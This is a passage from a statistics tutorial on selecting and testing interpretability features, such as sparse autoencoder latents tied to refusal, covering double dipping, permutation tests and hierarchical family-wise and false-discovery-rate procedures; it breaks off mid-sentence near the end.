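# Selecting neural-network features and testing them on the same data: when multiple-testing guarantees hold

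## Why a feature looks stronger on the data that suggested it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network, including which internal quantities change with its inputs and outputs. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, with one list per layer. A neuron is one entry in such a list. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, many researchers train a second model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as combinations of many learned directions, only a few of which are active on any given text. An SAE's learned units are called latents, and there may be thousands or millions of them. A feature is any internal unit that a researcher tests, whether a neuron, a direction in activation space, or a latent.

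To connect a feature with behaviour, the researcher also needs a behaviour label, written Y. If the behaviour is refusal, Y is 1 when the model declines a request and 0 when it complies. In a typical study, the researcher runs a few hundred prompts through the model, records how active each latent is on each prompt, correlates every latent with Y and looks at the top-ranked latents. The researcher then makes a claim such as "this latent is active when the model refuses", often citing the correlation as evidence.

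The same prompts are used both to pick one latent out of thousands and to measure how well that latent tracks the behaviour. A latent reaches the top of the ranking partly because it is associated with the behaviour and partly by luck, and the luck will not carry over to new prompts.

### Tests, error rates and shuffles

A null hypothesis is the statement that a test is designed to refute, here usually that a latent's activity is independent of Y. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For example, nine heads in ten tosses give p ≈ 0.02 against the hypothesis of a fair coin, counting results at least as lopsided in either direction. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, under the null, the probability that it is at most c is no greater than c, for any threshold c. If the null is true,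 rejecting it whenever p ≤ 0.05 therefore produces a false positive at most 5% of the time.

That guarantee applies to a single test. If you run twenty independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis is called the family-wise error rate (FWER). The simplest way to keep it at or below α is the Bonferroni correction, which rejects a hypothesis only if p ≤ α/m, where m is the number of tests. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the correction works however the tests depend on each other.

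An error guarantee can still be weaker than it sounds. Suppose a procedure tests at the 5% level whether any latent is related to refusal and, if the test rejects, declares every latent related. It makes false declarations at most 5% of the time when no latent is related, but when exactly one is strongly related, it almost always makes thousands of them. Strong control rules out such procedures because it requires the guarantee to hold whichever null hypotheses are true. Even strong control limits only the procedure's error rate, not the chance that a particular finding is false. As Hemerik points out, if all the null hypotheses are true, any rejection is certainly false. This matters when interpreting a literature that publishes only rejections.

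The false discovery rate (FDR), which Benjamini and Hochberg proposed, is more lenient. It is the expected share of rejections that are false, and *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (2005) defines that share as zero when there are no rejections. A procedure that typically reports 100 latents, about five of them false, has an FDR near 5% and an FWER near 100%.

Where does the p-value itself come from? For a correlation r over n observations, the textbook test computes

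$$T = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with a t-distribution. This is exact for normally distributed data and roughly right for other data when n is large. SAE latents are silent on most text, though, which is about as far from normal as data get, and very small p-values depend on the far tail, where the approximation is least reliable.

A permutation test avoids the assumption by shuffling the labels, recomputing the statistic each time, and checking how unusual the original value is among the shuffled ones. Hemerik gives an example of five cars whose weight and fuel economy have a correlation of −0.64. Five values have 120 possible orderings, and 29 of them, counting the original, give a correlation at least that large in absolute value. The p-value is 29/120, or 0.24, so a correlation that looks strong is not unusual in such a small sample.

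With 200 prompts nobody can try every ordering, so researchers draw B shuffles at random and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as extreme}}{B+1}.$$

If 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the original, the p-value is (4+1)/(999+1), or 5/1000, where the added 1 counts the original ordering. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, considered 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Without the added 1, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene were related to anything. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, since zero times any number is still zero. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B+1), so a Bonferroni correction over 10,000 latents at the 5% level needs at least 199,999 shuffles per latent to reject anything.

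The shuffling is valid when the observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) notes that independence is not required. For example, if a list has exactly 100 refusals and 100 compliances in random order, every ordering is equally likely, even though the entries are not independent because the first 199 determine the last. If instead the first 100 prompts came from a template that provokes refusal and the rest did not, the orderings are not equally likely, and shuffling all the entries freely is invalid.

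If a latent and Y are independent and the pairs are independent draws, then one variable is exchangeable given the other, as Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*. The original ordering's rank among random shuffles is then a matter of chance. In *Exact testing with random permutations*, Hemerik and Goeman (2014) proved that the test keeps its error level when the shuffles are drawn at random from a set that forms a group, which means that undoing a shuffle or combining two of them always gives another shuffle in the set. The set of all orderings is a group, but a hand-picked subset may not be. Ramdas and colleagues give an example with four observations and three permitted orderings in which pure noise produces p = 1/3 half of the time.

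### Ten thousand latents that have nothing to do with the label

Suppose we record 10,000 latents on 200 prompts. The latents have roughly normal activity and are independent of Y and, for simplicity, of each other, so every true correlation with Y is zero. The sample correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√199, or 0.071. The largest of the 10,000, ignoring sign, is usually about four standard deviations from zero, which is a correlation of about 0.28.

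A value of 0.28 gives T = 4.1 and a p-value of about 0.00006. The best of 10,000 useless latents should produce a result like this, even though it would look overwhelming on its own. Increasing the number of latents to 100,000 raises the typical maximum only slightly, to about 0.31, but using only 50 prompts raises it to about 0.53.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by 10,000, which raises it to 0.6, so the latent is no longer statistically significant. But the correction doesn't change the correlation of 0.28. The researcher might still list the latent as "the most refusal-related, r = 0.28", even though that correlation is entirely noise. On 200 fresh prompts, the same latent would have a correlation between −0.14 and 0.14 95% of the time.

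The inflation remains even when a latent passes the corrected test. Suppose we add a latent with a true correlation of 0.2. To pass at the 5% level after correction, it needs a sample correlation of about 0.32, which it reaches in roughly 4 of 100 repetitions of the study. In those repetitions, the p-value is valid and the researcher correctly rejects the null hypothesis, but the reported correlation averages 0.34, about 70% too high. A stricter threshold makes this worse for weak effects, because they pass only in samples that greatly overstate them.

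### Many tests, selection and inflation are separate problems

Each of these problems can occur without the others, and each needs a different fix. People often treat them as one problem, perhaps because a single search through latents produces all of them.

Running many tests produces false positives even when nobody selects among the results. A researcher who publishes all 10,000 p-values from the example, in order of latent number, will still have about 500 below 0.05. In this case, a multiple-testing correction fully solves the problem because the number of tests is known.

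Selecting a hypothesis from the data can invalidate even a single test on the same data. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2021) simulated 100 observations of two variables with no structure. They used a clustering algorithm to divide the observations into three groups, then tested once whether two of the groups, chosen at random, had different means. Over 2,000 simulated datasets, the p-values were far too small because the algorithm had put nearby points together, which made the groups differ. A Bonferroni correction would not help, since there is only one test.

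Splitting the data did not make the test valid either, because the procedure had to use the held-out observations' values to group them and then tested those same values. By contrast, grouping features without using Y and then testing the groups against shuffled labels can be valid.

Bonferroni accounts for the selection in the 10,000-latent example only because that selection is simple. The researcher took the smallest of 10,000 p-values, and the correction allows for all 10,000. If the researcher had also looked at plots, dropped some latents, merged others and changed the definition of refusal, there would be no defensible number of tests to correct for.

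An effect estimate can be inflated even when the researcher runs only one test and that test is valid. Suppose a researcher names one latent in advance, its true correlation with Y is 0.1, and the result is published only if p ≤ 0.05. With 200 prompts, the result is published about 29% of the time, and the published correlation averages 0.18. Measuring the effect again on new data and reporting the new estimate regardless of its value removes the bias.

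### Double dipping in neuroscience

Brain imaging researchers confronted the same problem around 2009. At about the same time, a scan of a dead salmon showed apparent brain activity, a result that critics of AI interpretability have since cited. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. A researcher looking for voxels that correlate with a personality score faces much the same problem as one looking for latents that correlate with refusal.

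Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, examined published correlations, some as high as 0.88 and even 0.96, between brain activity and traits such as proneness to anxiety. These seemed too high because measurement noise limits how large an observed correlation can be. With plausible reliabilities of 0.8 for the questionnaires and 0.7 for the scans, the maximum is just under 0.75 even if the underlying relationship is perfect. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations and received replies about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the behavioural measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Most of the implausibly high values came from these 28 articles.

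Their simulation, which resembles the latent example, used pure noise for 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels. Averaging the voxels that passed p < 0.01 gave a very high correlation and a good-looking scatterplot.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues defined "double dipping" as using the same data to select something and to analyse what was selected. They warned that this invalidates the inference unless the test statistic is independent of the selection rule under the null hypothesis. They call an analysis circular when its assumptions distort its results. Of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, they found at least one such analysis in 57 and could not tell for another 20. They did not conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion might be small or irrelevant to those claims.

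The bias from selecting and testing on the same data can also be large. In one of their experiments, subjects looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They chose voxels using all the data, then separated training data from test data, and could apparently decode both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy. Random numbers put through the same steps gave equivalent results. When they chose voxels using independent data, accuracy for the task fell to chance, which showed that the effect was spurious, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

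A second demonstration shows that a multiple-testing correction may not be enough. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, with proper control of the FWER, and then tested A against B in those voxels. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs.

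Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations”*, called Vul and colleagues' argument overstated and reduced it to two points that neuroimagers already knew, one of them the need to account for multiple tests. They have a good case on whether a correlation exists at all. Vul and colleagues granted that a properly implemented correction should settle that question, though they doubted that many of the corrections in use were proper. But the critics of the practice seem clearly right about the size of the correlation, because readers take a correlation coefficient as a measure of strength, and correcting the p-value doesn't shrink the coefficient.

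The habit continued after the debate ended. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first.

Vul and colleagues recommended either choosing voxels on half the data and measuring the correlation on the other half, or choosing them by a rule that does not use the behavioural scores. Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that the seemingly neutral rule of picking voxels by the sum of their average responses to conditions A and B can bias a later comparison of A with B if one condition has more data. Similarly, with 50 refusals and 150 compliances, ranking latents by the sum of the two group averages favours latents whose average over the refusals is high by chance, because the average over the smaller group is noisier. This ranking also needs Y to form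 the groups, whereas ranking by the plain average over all 200 prompts does not use Y.

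## How hierarchical testing controls the chance of any false finding

A Bonferroni correction over 10,000 latents ignores the fact that many of them are active on much the same texts. In hierarchical testing, the researcher arranges the latents in a tree, with all of them together at the top, clusters of similar latents below, and single latents at the bottom. The researcher first tests whether Y is related to any latent. If that test rejects its null hypothesis, the researcher tests each cluster, and then tests single latents only in the clusters whose null hypothesis was rejected. Lynch and Guo (2016) describe a precedent in brain imaging, where Benjamini and Heller tested whole brain regions and then the voxels inside the significant ones.

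The null hypothesis for a cluster, or cluster hypothesis, is that Y is independent of all the latents in the cluster jointly. A permutation test can use any statistic that measures the cluster's relation with Y, such as the correlation between Y and the cluster's average activity. Shuffling the labels doesn't change any prompt's activations, so the correlations between latents stay the same.

### When the data cannot single out one latent

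Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.95 and only the first is directly related to refusal. If the researcher correlates each latent with refusal separately, both show nearly the same association, so the researcher can't tell which one has the direct relation. A regression of refusal on both latents estimates what each adds to the other, but their correlation makes each coefficient's standard error 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or 3.2, times as large as it would be if the latents were uncorrelated. As a result, it may be that neither coefficient differs significantly from zero, even though the pair clearly predicts refusal. The researcher can then claim only that at least one of the two latents is related to refusal.

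Kuerban (2013), in *A Tutorial on the Inheritance Procedure for Multiple Testing of Tree-structured Hypotheses*, describes the same difficulty in genetics. Variants within one gene are often highly correlated, so a study may link the gene to a trait without being able to link any single variant to it. According to *A Sequential Rejection Testing Method for High-Dimensional Regression with Correlated Variables*, small clusters or even single variables lower in the tree can reach significance when the signal is strong and correlations are modest, but only larger groups do when the signal is weak or correlations are high.

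### A threshold in proportion to cluster size

Each test in the tree needs a level, meaning the threshold at or below which its p-value leads to rejection. Meinshausen (2008), in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance*, set the level in proportion to the size of the cluster. With m latents in total, the procedure rejects the hypothesis for a cluster C, which contains |C| latents, if it has already rejected every hypothesis above C in the tree and

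$$p_C \le \alpha\,\frac{|C|}{m}.$$

The top hypothesis therefore has level α, a cluster with half the latents has level α/2, and a single latent has level α/m, the same as under Bonferroni.

Hierarchical testing controls the FWER even though the significance levels within each layer of the tree add up to α, so the total across layers exceeds α. The proof uses the topmost true null hypotheses, which are those with only false null hypotheses above them.

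Suppose the procedure rejects some true hypothesis. On the path from the top of the tree down to it, the first true hypothesis is topmost, and the procedure must have rejected that one too in order to get past it. So the procedure cannot make any error without making one at a topmost hypothesis. Any two clusters in a tree are either disjoint or nested, and two topmost clusters cannot be nested, because the larger would then be a true hypothesis above the smaller. The topmost clusters are therefore disjoint, and their sizes add up to at most m. By the inequality behind the Bonferroni correction,

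$$\text{FWER} \le \sum_{C\ \text{topmost}} \alpha\,\frac{|C|}{m} \le \alpha.$$

This is strong control, because the argument holds whichever hypotheses are true. It needs a valid p-value for each cluster but assumes nothing about how the p-values depend on each other. The p-values can even come from repeated sample splits, as in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013). Because the sum runs over a fixed list of clusters, the simplest case is a tree that the researcher drew up beforehand. However, Kim, Roquain and van de Wiel (2010) proved in *Spatial Clustering of Array CGH Features in Combination with Hierarchical Multiple Testing* that permutation tests also allow certain clusters learned from the tested data.

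### An example with 1,024 latents

Take 1,024 latents in 32 clusters of 32, with α = 0.05. The levels are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Number | Level | Fewest shuffles that allow a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Cluster of 32 | 32 | 0.00156 | 639 |
| Single latent | 1,024 | 0.0000488 | 20,479 |

The threshold for a single latent is at least as strict as under Bonferroni, and its cluster must also pass. The threshold for a cluster is 32 times as lenient. This fits Meinshausen's description of the method as having power comparable to a Bonferroni-type correction for individual variables and "dramatically larger power" for coarser groups.

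To see what that can be worth, suppose every latent in one cluster has a true correlation of 0.15 with refusal and of 0.3 with each of the others, and that activity is roughly normal. On 200 prompts, a single latent needs a sample correlation of about 0.28 to pass, which each one reaches about 2.5% of the time. On average, fewer than one of the 32 passes. Averaging the 32 latents cancels much of their separate noise, so the average has a true correlation of 0.26 with refusal. It needs only 0.22 to pass, and does so about 73% of the time. (The top hypothesis need not get in the way. If its p-value is 32 times the smallest cluster p-value, it passes whenever any cluster does.)

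The gain depends on the cluster test. If the researcher sets the cluster's p-value to 32 times the smallest p-value among its members, the cluster passes exactly when one of its latents passes the Bonferroni threshold, so the tree adds nothing. A test on the cluster's average does better when many latents are each weakly related to refusal. But it can miss a cluster in which one latent is strongly related to refusal and the other 31 are unrelated, and the procedure then never tests the strong one. The researcher has to choose the cluster test before seeing the results.

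The last column of the table gives the minimum number of shuffles, which follows from the smallest possible permutation p-value, 1/(B+1) with B shuffles. At that minimum, a cluster or latent passes only if its test statistic is more extreme with the original labels than with any shuffle, so careful researchers would use several times as many. The computation is modest because the tree limits how many latents are tested. Running 20,479 shuffles for all 1,024 latents takes about 21 million correlations, but if only three clusters pass, their 96 latents need about 2 million.

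The number of prompts limits how small an exact permutation p-value can be, however many shuffles are run. Ten prompts with five refusals have only 252 distinct labellings, so the p-value can't fall below 1/252, about 0.004, even if the association is very strong.

### The general principle behind step-by-step rejection

*The Sequential Rejection Principle of Familywise Error Control* (Goeman and Solari, 2010) gives two conditions under which any procedure that rejects hypotheses in steps has strong control. R is the set of hypotheses rejected so far, and N(R) is the set the procedure would reject next. The procedure starts with R empty, adds N(R) to R, and repeats until R stops changing. F is the set of all false null hypotheses, which the researcher doesn't know.

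The monotonicity condition is that earlier rejections never make later ones harder. Formally, whenever R is a subset of S,

$$N(R) \subseteq N(S) \cup S.$$

If the procedure would reject a hypothesis after rejecting the set R, it would also reject that hypothesis after rejecting any larger set S that contains R, unless the hypothesis is already in S. When the procedure compares each p-value with a level, this means that a hypothesis's level never falls as the set of rejections grows.

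The single-step condition concerns one imaginary situation, in which the procedure has rejected every false null hypothesis and no true one. From there, the chance that its next step rejects a true one must be at most α:

$$P\big(N(F) \subseteq F\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With probability at least 1 − α, N(F) contains no true hypothesis. Suppose this happens. The procedure starts with an empty set of rejections, which is a subset of F. If all its rejections after some step are in F, then by monotonicity, every hypothesis it rejects next is in N(F) or in F, and so in F either way. By induction, the procedure never rejects a true hypothesis.

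Meinshausen's rule satisfies both conditions. A cluster's level never falls, because it is zero until the procedure has rejected every hypothesis above it and α|C|/m afterwards. When the procedure has rejected all the false hypotheses and no true ones, the only hypotheses left to test at that point are the topmost true ones, whose levels add up to at most α.

Keeping the levels at or below α in total at each step is not enough without monotonicity, as a counterexample by Goeman and Solari shows. In a version with numbers, a procedure tests two hypotheses, J and K, at 0.01 each, and they have follow-up hypotheses J′ and K′. If the procedure rejects only J, it tests J′ at 0.04, and likewise for K and K′. If it rejects both J and K, it tests J′ and K′ at 0.025 each. The levels never add up to more than 0.05.

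Suppose J and K are false, J′ and K′ are true, and all four p-values depend on a single random number. The p-values can be linked so that the procedure rejects J alone whenever the p-value for J′ is below 0.04, and K alone whenever the p-value for K′ is below 0.04. These two events cannot happen together, and each has probability 0.04, so the FWER is at least 0.08. The error rate rises because whenever a follow-up test would give a false positive, the first step selects that test. Monotonicity rules out this procedure, because the level for J′ drops from 0.04 to 0.025 when K is rejected along with J.

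The principle also covers procedures that improve on Bonferroni by using the correlations between latents. Bonferroni allows for the worst possible dependence, so if a cluster consisted of 32 exact copies of one latent, dividing the level by 32 would make the test stricter than necessary. Goeman and Solari show that one can instead repeatedly shuffle the labels, record the largest statistic each time among the hypotheses not yet rejected, and use an upper quantile of those maximums as the threshold. With 32 exact copies, the maximum equals their shared statistic, so the threshold is the same as for a single latent. This method requires that shuffling leave the joint distribution of the statistics for all true null hypotheses unchanged, which is a stronger assumption than Bonferroni's requirement of a valid p-value for each one.

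### Reusing the level of rejected hypotheses

Meinshausen's rule leaves some of the error allowance α unused, because a latent's share is no longer needed once the procedure has rejected that latent individually. Goeman and Solari therefore replace m in the formula with the number of latents not yet rejected. This usually raises the remaining thresholds only slightly, but it doesn't weaken the error guarantee. After 16 rejections among 1,024 latents, each remaining threshold is multiplied by 1,024/1,008, an increase of 1.6%.

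*The Inheritance Procedure* (Goeman and Finos, 2012) describes a method that is also never less powerful than Meinshausen's. The top hypothesis starts with all of α. When the procedure rejects a hypothesis, it divides that hypothesis's level among its children in proportion to their size. When it rejects the hypothesis for a single latent, which has no children, it passes the level to the other latents in that cluster. If none of those remain, it passes the level to the nearest branch with hypotheses left to test.

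Kuerban works through a tree with three single hypotheses, where A stands alone and B and C form a pair. After the procedure rejects the top hypothesis, A has level α/3 and the pair has 2α/3. If the procedure rejects the pair hypothesis, B and C each get α/3. If it then rejects one of them, say B, C's level rises to 2α/3, and if it also rejects C, A's level rises to α. The levels of the hypotheses being tested always total α, which gives the single-step condition, and they never decrease, which gives monotonicity.

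In the example with 1,024 latents, rejecting 16 of the 32 latents in a cluster doubles the threshold for the other 16, to about 0.0001. The procedure gains power where it has already made rejections, so its rejections tend to be close together in the tree. According to Kuerban, Goeman and Finos consider such results easier to interpret.

But these gains begin only when the procedure rejects a single latent, which may never happen if latents are highly correlated. Renaux and Bühlmann (2021), in *Efficient Multiple Testing Adjustment for Hierarchical Inference*, proposed the Sparse-Branches rule for this case. When one cluster is significant and its sibling is not, the rule also passes the sibling's level down to the significant cluster's children. They compared it with Meinshausen's rule on 46 traits of yeast colonies and 4,410 genetic markers. Sparse-Branches found smaller significant groups,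 and for one trait its last test had a level 920 times as high as under Meinshausen's rule. In data on vitamin B2 production in bacteria, with 71 samples and 4,088 genes, it narrowed one significant group from 14 genes to two and another from five to three.

Renaux and Bühlmann's proof that the rule has strong control does not work. It adds up error probabilities over the groups the procedure reports, which depend on the data, but the inequality it uses requires a fixed list of groups.

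The failure occurs, for example, when 1,024 latents are arranged in a tree that splits in half ten times and exactly one latent has a very strong relation with Y. The procedure follows the path down to that latent, and at each split it also tests the other half, which has no relation with Y. Because the rule passes on the level of the halves it does not reject, it tests each of them at α/2. Renaux and Bühlmann point this out for a procedure that goes down a single branch. If α is 0.05 and the ten tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%, whereas Meinshausen's rule keeps it below 5%. The level-passing rule gains the most power when the signal runs down a single branch, but it does not control the error rate in that case. A researcher who needs a guarantee should use the inheritance procedure instead.

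### Shaffer's improvement and the exclusive-or

The procedure can also gain power from the logical relationship between a cluster's hypothesis and those of its members. Suppose it has correctly rejected the hypothesis for a cluster of two latents. If a cluster hypothesis is false only when at least one of its members' hypotheses is false, then at most one of the two latents' hypotheses can be true. At most one false rejection is then possible, so the procedure can test each latent at twice the usual level. The single-step condition allows this because it applies only when all earlier rejections were correct. Juliet Shaffer introduced the idea in 1986, and Meinshausen built it into a version of the tree procedure.

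The factor of 2 applies to pairs. By the formula in Kuerban, a cluster of k equal members allows a factor of k/(k − 1) until the procedure rejects the first member. For clusters of 32, the factor is 32/31, a gain of about 3%.

Shaffer's improvement assumes that a cluster's hypothesis is true whenever the hypotheses for all its members are true. This holds in a regression, where "both coefficients are zero" means the same as "the first is zero and the second is zero", but it can fail when the hypotheses are about independence.

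Suppose two latents are active independently, each on half of the prompts, and the model refuses exactly when one is active and the other is not (exclusive-or). Whether the first latent is active or silent, the model refuses half of the time, because the second latent is active half of the time. Refusal is therefore independent of the first latent and, by the same reasoning, of the second. Both single hypotheses are true, but the cluster hypothesis is false because the two latents together completely determine refusal.

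If these are the only two latents, the ordinary rule tests the pair at 0.05 and each latent at 0.025, which keeps the FWER at or below 0.05. Shaffer's improvement raises the level for each latent to 0.05, which doubles the bound to 0.10. The actual FWER is then about 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, because the two tests are nearly independent.

This requires a cluster test that can detect the exclusive-or. A test on the cluster's average activity would seldom reject, because the average has no correlation with refusal either. But a researcher who trains a small nonlinear classifier on the cluster and compares its accuracy with that on shuffled labels would reject almost every time, given enough prompts. Such tests are attractive because they detect combinations. With clusters of any size, giving up Shaffer's factor makes little difference. The ordinary versions of Meinshausen's rule and the inheritance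 procedure remain valid, because their proofs require only that when a cluster's hypothesis is true, its members' hypotheses are true too.

### Making single latents easier to detect

Lahouel, Geman and Younes (2019), in *Coarse-to-fine multiple testing strategies*, note that Meinshausen's method offers limited improvement for individual hypotheses, and they try to do better there. Their procedure reports a latent only if both the latent and its cluster pass their tests. It exploits the fact that a latent in an unrelated cluster can be reported only if both tests pass by chance.

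The difficulty is that the two pieces of luck are not independent. An unrelated cluster passes when chance lines its latents up with the labels, and the same chance makes the single latents look good. Lahouel and colleagues call this survivorship bias. They deal with it by ranking a latent's score only among the shuffles in which its cluster would also have passed. If θ_G is the threshold for clusters, θ_V the threshold for this restricted p-value and θ′_V the threshold for the latent's ordinary p-value, then with enough shuffles

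$$\text{FWER} \le m\,\theta_G\,\theta_V + J\,\theta'_V,$$

where J is the number of latents in clusters that contain at least one related latent. In those clusters the cluster test gives no protection, since it ought to pass, so the ordinary threshold has to do the work. The fewer such clusters there are, the more lenient that threshold can be.

Suppose a researcher knows that at most three of the 32 clusters contain anything related to refusal, so J is at most 96. Splitting α = 0.05 equally between the two terms allows θ_G = θ_V = 0.0049 and θ′_V = 0.00026. The ordinary threshold for a single latent, θ′_V, is about five times as lenient as Bonferroni's. But the restricted p-value needs many shuffles. An unrelated cluster passes in only about one shuffle in 200, so 20,000 shuffles leave about 100 for the comparison. The exact bound includes a correction for this small number.

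Researchers will rarely know J, so Lahouel and colleagues estimate an upper limit on it from the data. They assume that a cluster with a related latent almost always has a p-value below some lenient cutoff, which they set at 0.3 in their simulations. Clusters weakly related to the behaviour could break that assumption, and the limit on J might then be too low. If the related latents are spread over many clusters, the procedure still controls the FWER but loses its advantage.

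### Whether to control the FWER or the FDR

If a list of findings is free of errors, every part of it is too. So when a procedure controls the FWER, a researcher can look through the findings and report only the three most interesting latents, and the guarantee still holds.

Controlling the FDR does not give this protection. Suppose a procedure reports 100 latents, of which 95 are truly related to refusal and lie in three clusters, while the other five are false and lie in five different clusters. Although only 5% of the reported latents are false, five of the eight clusters contain only false ones. If a researcher sets aside the three large clusters as already known and writes about the rest, every finding they report will be false.

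Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Hypotheses on a tree*, make the same point about genes and the variants within them, and demonstrate it in a simulation. One group contained 90 real effects, while other groups contained few or none. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the FDR, kept the rate at its target across all the individual hypotheses but failed to control it for the groups. The many true findings in the large group allowed more false ones in other groups without pushing the overall rate above its target.

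Still, Bogomolov and colleagues argue that controlling the FWER can be too strict for research that aims to generate hypotheses. Their alternative, TreeBH, controls an FDR for each layer of the tree. For single latents, the error rate is the share of false findings within each selected cluster, averaged over the selected clusters. In the example above, that share would be 0 in three clusters and 1 in five, averaging 62.5%. A procedure that routinely produced such lists would fail badly to control this error rate.

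The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts n p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/n, where q is the target rate. It then rejects the k smallest. TreeBH applies this procedure first to the clusters and then within each selected cluster, where it multiplies the target by the fraction of clusters selected. With q = 0.05 and four of 32 clusters selected, the target within each is 0.05 × 4/32, or 0.00625. In a selected cluster of 32 latents, the procedure then rejects the smallest p-value if it is at most 0.0002, and the eight smallest if the eighth is at most 0.0016. Meinshausen's rule would require each latent's p-value to be at most 0.00005.

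The extra power comes with weaker guarantees. The main theorem for TreeBH assumes a form of positive dependence, roughly that p-values tend to be large or small together, and a particular formula for combining them into cluster p-values. Based on simulations, Bogomolov and colleagues think the method tolerates many other kinds of dependence. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all selected clusters, not to a few latents that somebody picks out afterwards.

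The choice should depend on how the findings will be used. Lahouel and colleagues prefer the FWER when follow-up experiments are so expensive that even one false lead is unwelcome. If a researcher plans to retest every listed latent on new prompts, a few false findings do little harm, and TreeBH will probably produce a more useful list. A paper that names one latent as the refusal latent based on the search alone needs to control the FWER.

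## When clustering and testing on one dataset is valid

The proof that Meinshausen's rule controls the FWER adds up significance levels over a fixed list of clusters. But researchers often cluster latents by their activity on the same prompts they use for the tests, so a new sample of prompts would give a different list. Kim and colleagues proved that the tests can still be valid, so researchers don't have to set prompts aside for the clustering. Their study used tumour tissue samples instead of prompts and stretches of DNA instead of latents, but the theorem doesn't depend on either.

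### The theorem, line by line

Let X be the activations of all latents on n prompts, X_j the activations of latent j, and Y the list of n behaviour labels. A clustering rule Â uses X to divide the latents into clusters. The theorem assumes that the prompts, each with its activations and label, are independent draws from one distribution. It also requires the rule to be label-blind (it uses X but not Y) and order-invariant (it gives the same clusters whatever order the prompts come in).

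The null hypothesis for latent j is that Y and X_j are independent given that the rule produced the clustering A. This conditional null differs from the unconditional null that Y and X_j are independent.

Take any fixed reordering σ of the prompts. Y^σ is the list of labels in the new order, X^σ is the activations in the new order, and q stands for P(X_j = x_j | Â(X) = A). Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
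P(Y=y^\sigma,\ X_j=x_j \mid \hat A(X)=A)
&= P(Y=y^\sigma \mid \hat A(X)=A)\; q && (1)\\
&= P(Y^\sigma=y^\sigma \mid \hat A(X^\sigma)=A)\; q && (2)\\
&= P(Y^\sigma=y^\sigma \mid \hat A(X)=A)\; q && (3)\\
&= P(Y=y \mid \hat A(X)=A)\; q && (4)\\
&= P(Y=y,\ X_j=x_j \mid \hat A(X)=A) && (5)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 1 uses the null hypothesis that the labels and the latent are independent given the clustering, so their joint probability is a product. Line 2 uses the assumption that the prompt-label pairs are drawn independently from one distribution. Reordering the pairs then doesn't change the dataset's distribution, so X^σ and Y^σ can replace X and Y. Exchangeable pairs would be enough, but prompts that share a template or a conversation may not be exchangeable. Line 3 uses order invariance, since Â(X^σ) and Â(X) are the same clustering. Line 4 needs no assumption, because two lists reordered in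 the same way match if and only if the original lists match. Line 5 uses the null hypothesis again to turn the product back into a joint probability.

So for a given clustering, a shuffled list of labels is as likely to occur with these activations as the original list. The original's rank among the shuffles is therefore random, so the permutation p-value is valid given the clustering. The same five lines work for a cluster hypothesis if we replace X_j with the activations of all latents in the cluster.

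Most clustering rules that sum a quantity over the prompts, such as a correlation or a log-likelihood, are order-invariant, but an algorithm that starts from the first few prompts in the file is not. Order dependence can make the test invalid. Suppose that latent 1 is positively related to refusal, that latent 2 is unrelated to both, and that a rule joins the two latents only if each is more active on the first half of the prompts than on the second. When the rule joins them, the first half tends to contain more refusals, and latent 2 is also more active there. The conditional null still holds for latent 2, but latent 2 and refusal now share a trend across the prompt order. Shuffling destroys that trend, so the test rejects slightly too often.

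The five lines of algebra hold even for a rule that uses the labels, provided it keeps each label with its prompt and ignores the order of the prompts. Label-blindness matters because a rule that uses the labels can make the null hypothesis false. Suppose the rule picks the latent most correlated with refusal, and it picks latent 7. Given that choice, latent 7 is correlated with refusal in this sample, so the two are not independent given the selection, even if no latent has anything to do with refusal. Rejecting the conditional null is then correct, but only because the selection made it false. A label-blind rule can't create an association in this way unless some latent is already related to the labels.

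### The procedure

Kim and colleagues use a two-layer tree of clusters and their members, with no hypothesis at the top. The test statistic for a cluster is the smallest p-value among its members. They recompute this minimum after each shuffle of the labels to find the cluster's p-value.

They preferred it to an average-type statistic, such as the median p-value, because of the clusters they expected in their data. Either a cluster's members would be nearly identical, in which case the choice hardly matters, or only a few of them would be related to the label.

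If there are K clusters, and the procedure has rejected d of them together with all their members, then the level for each remaining cluster is

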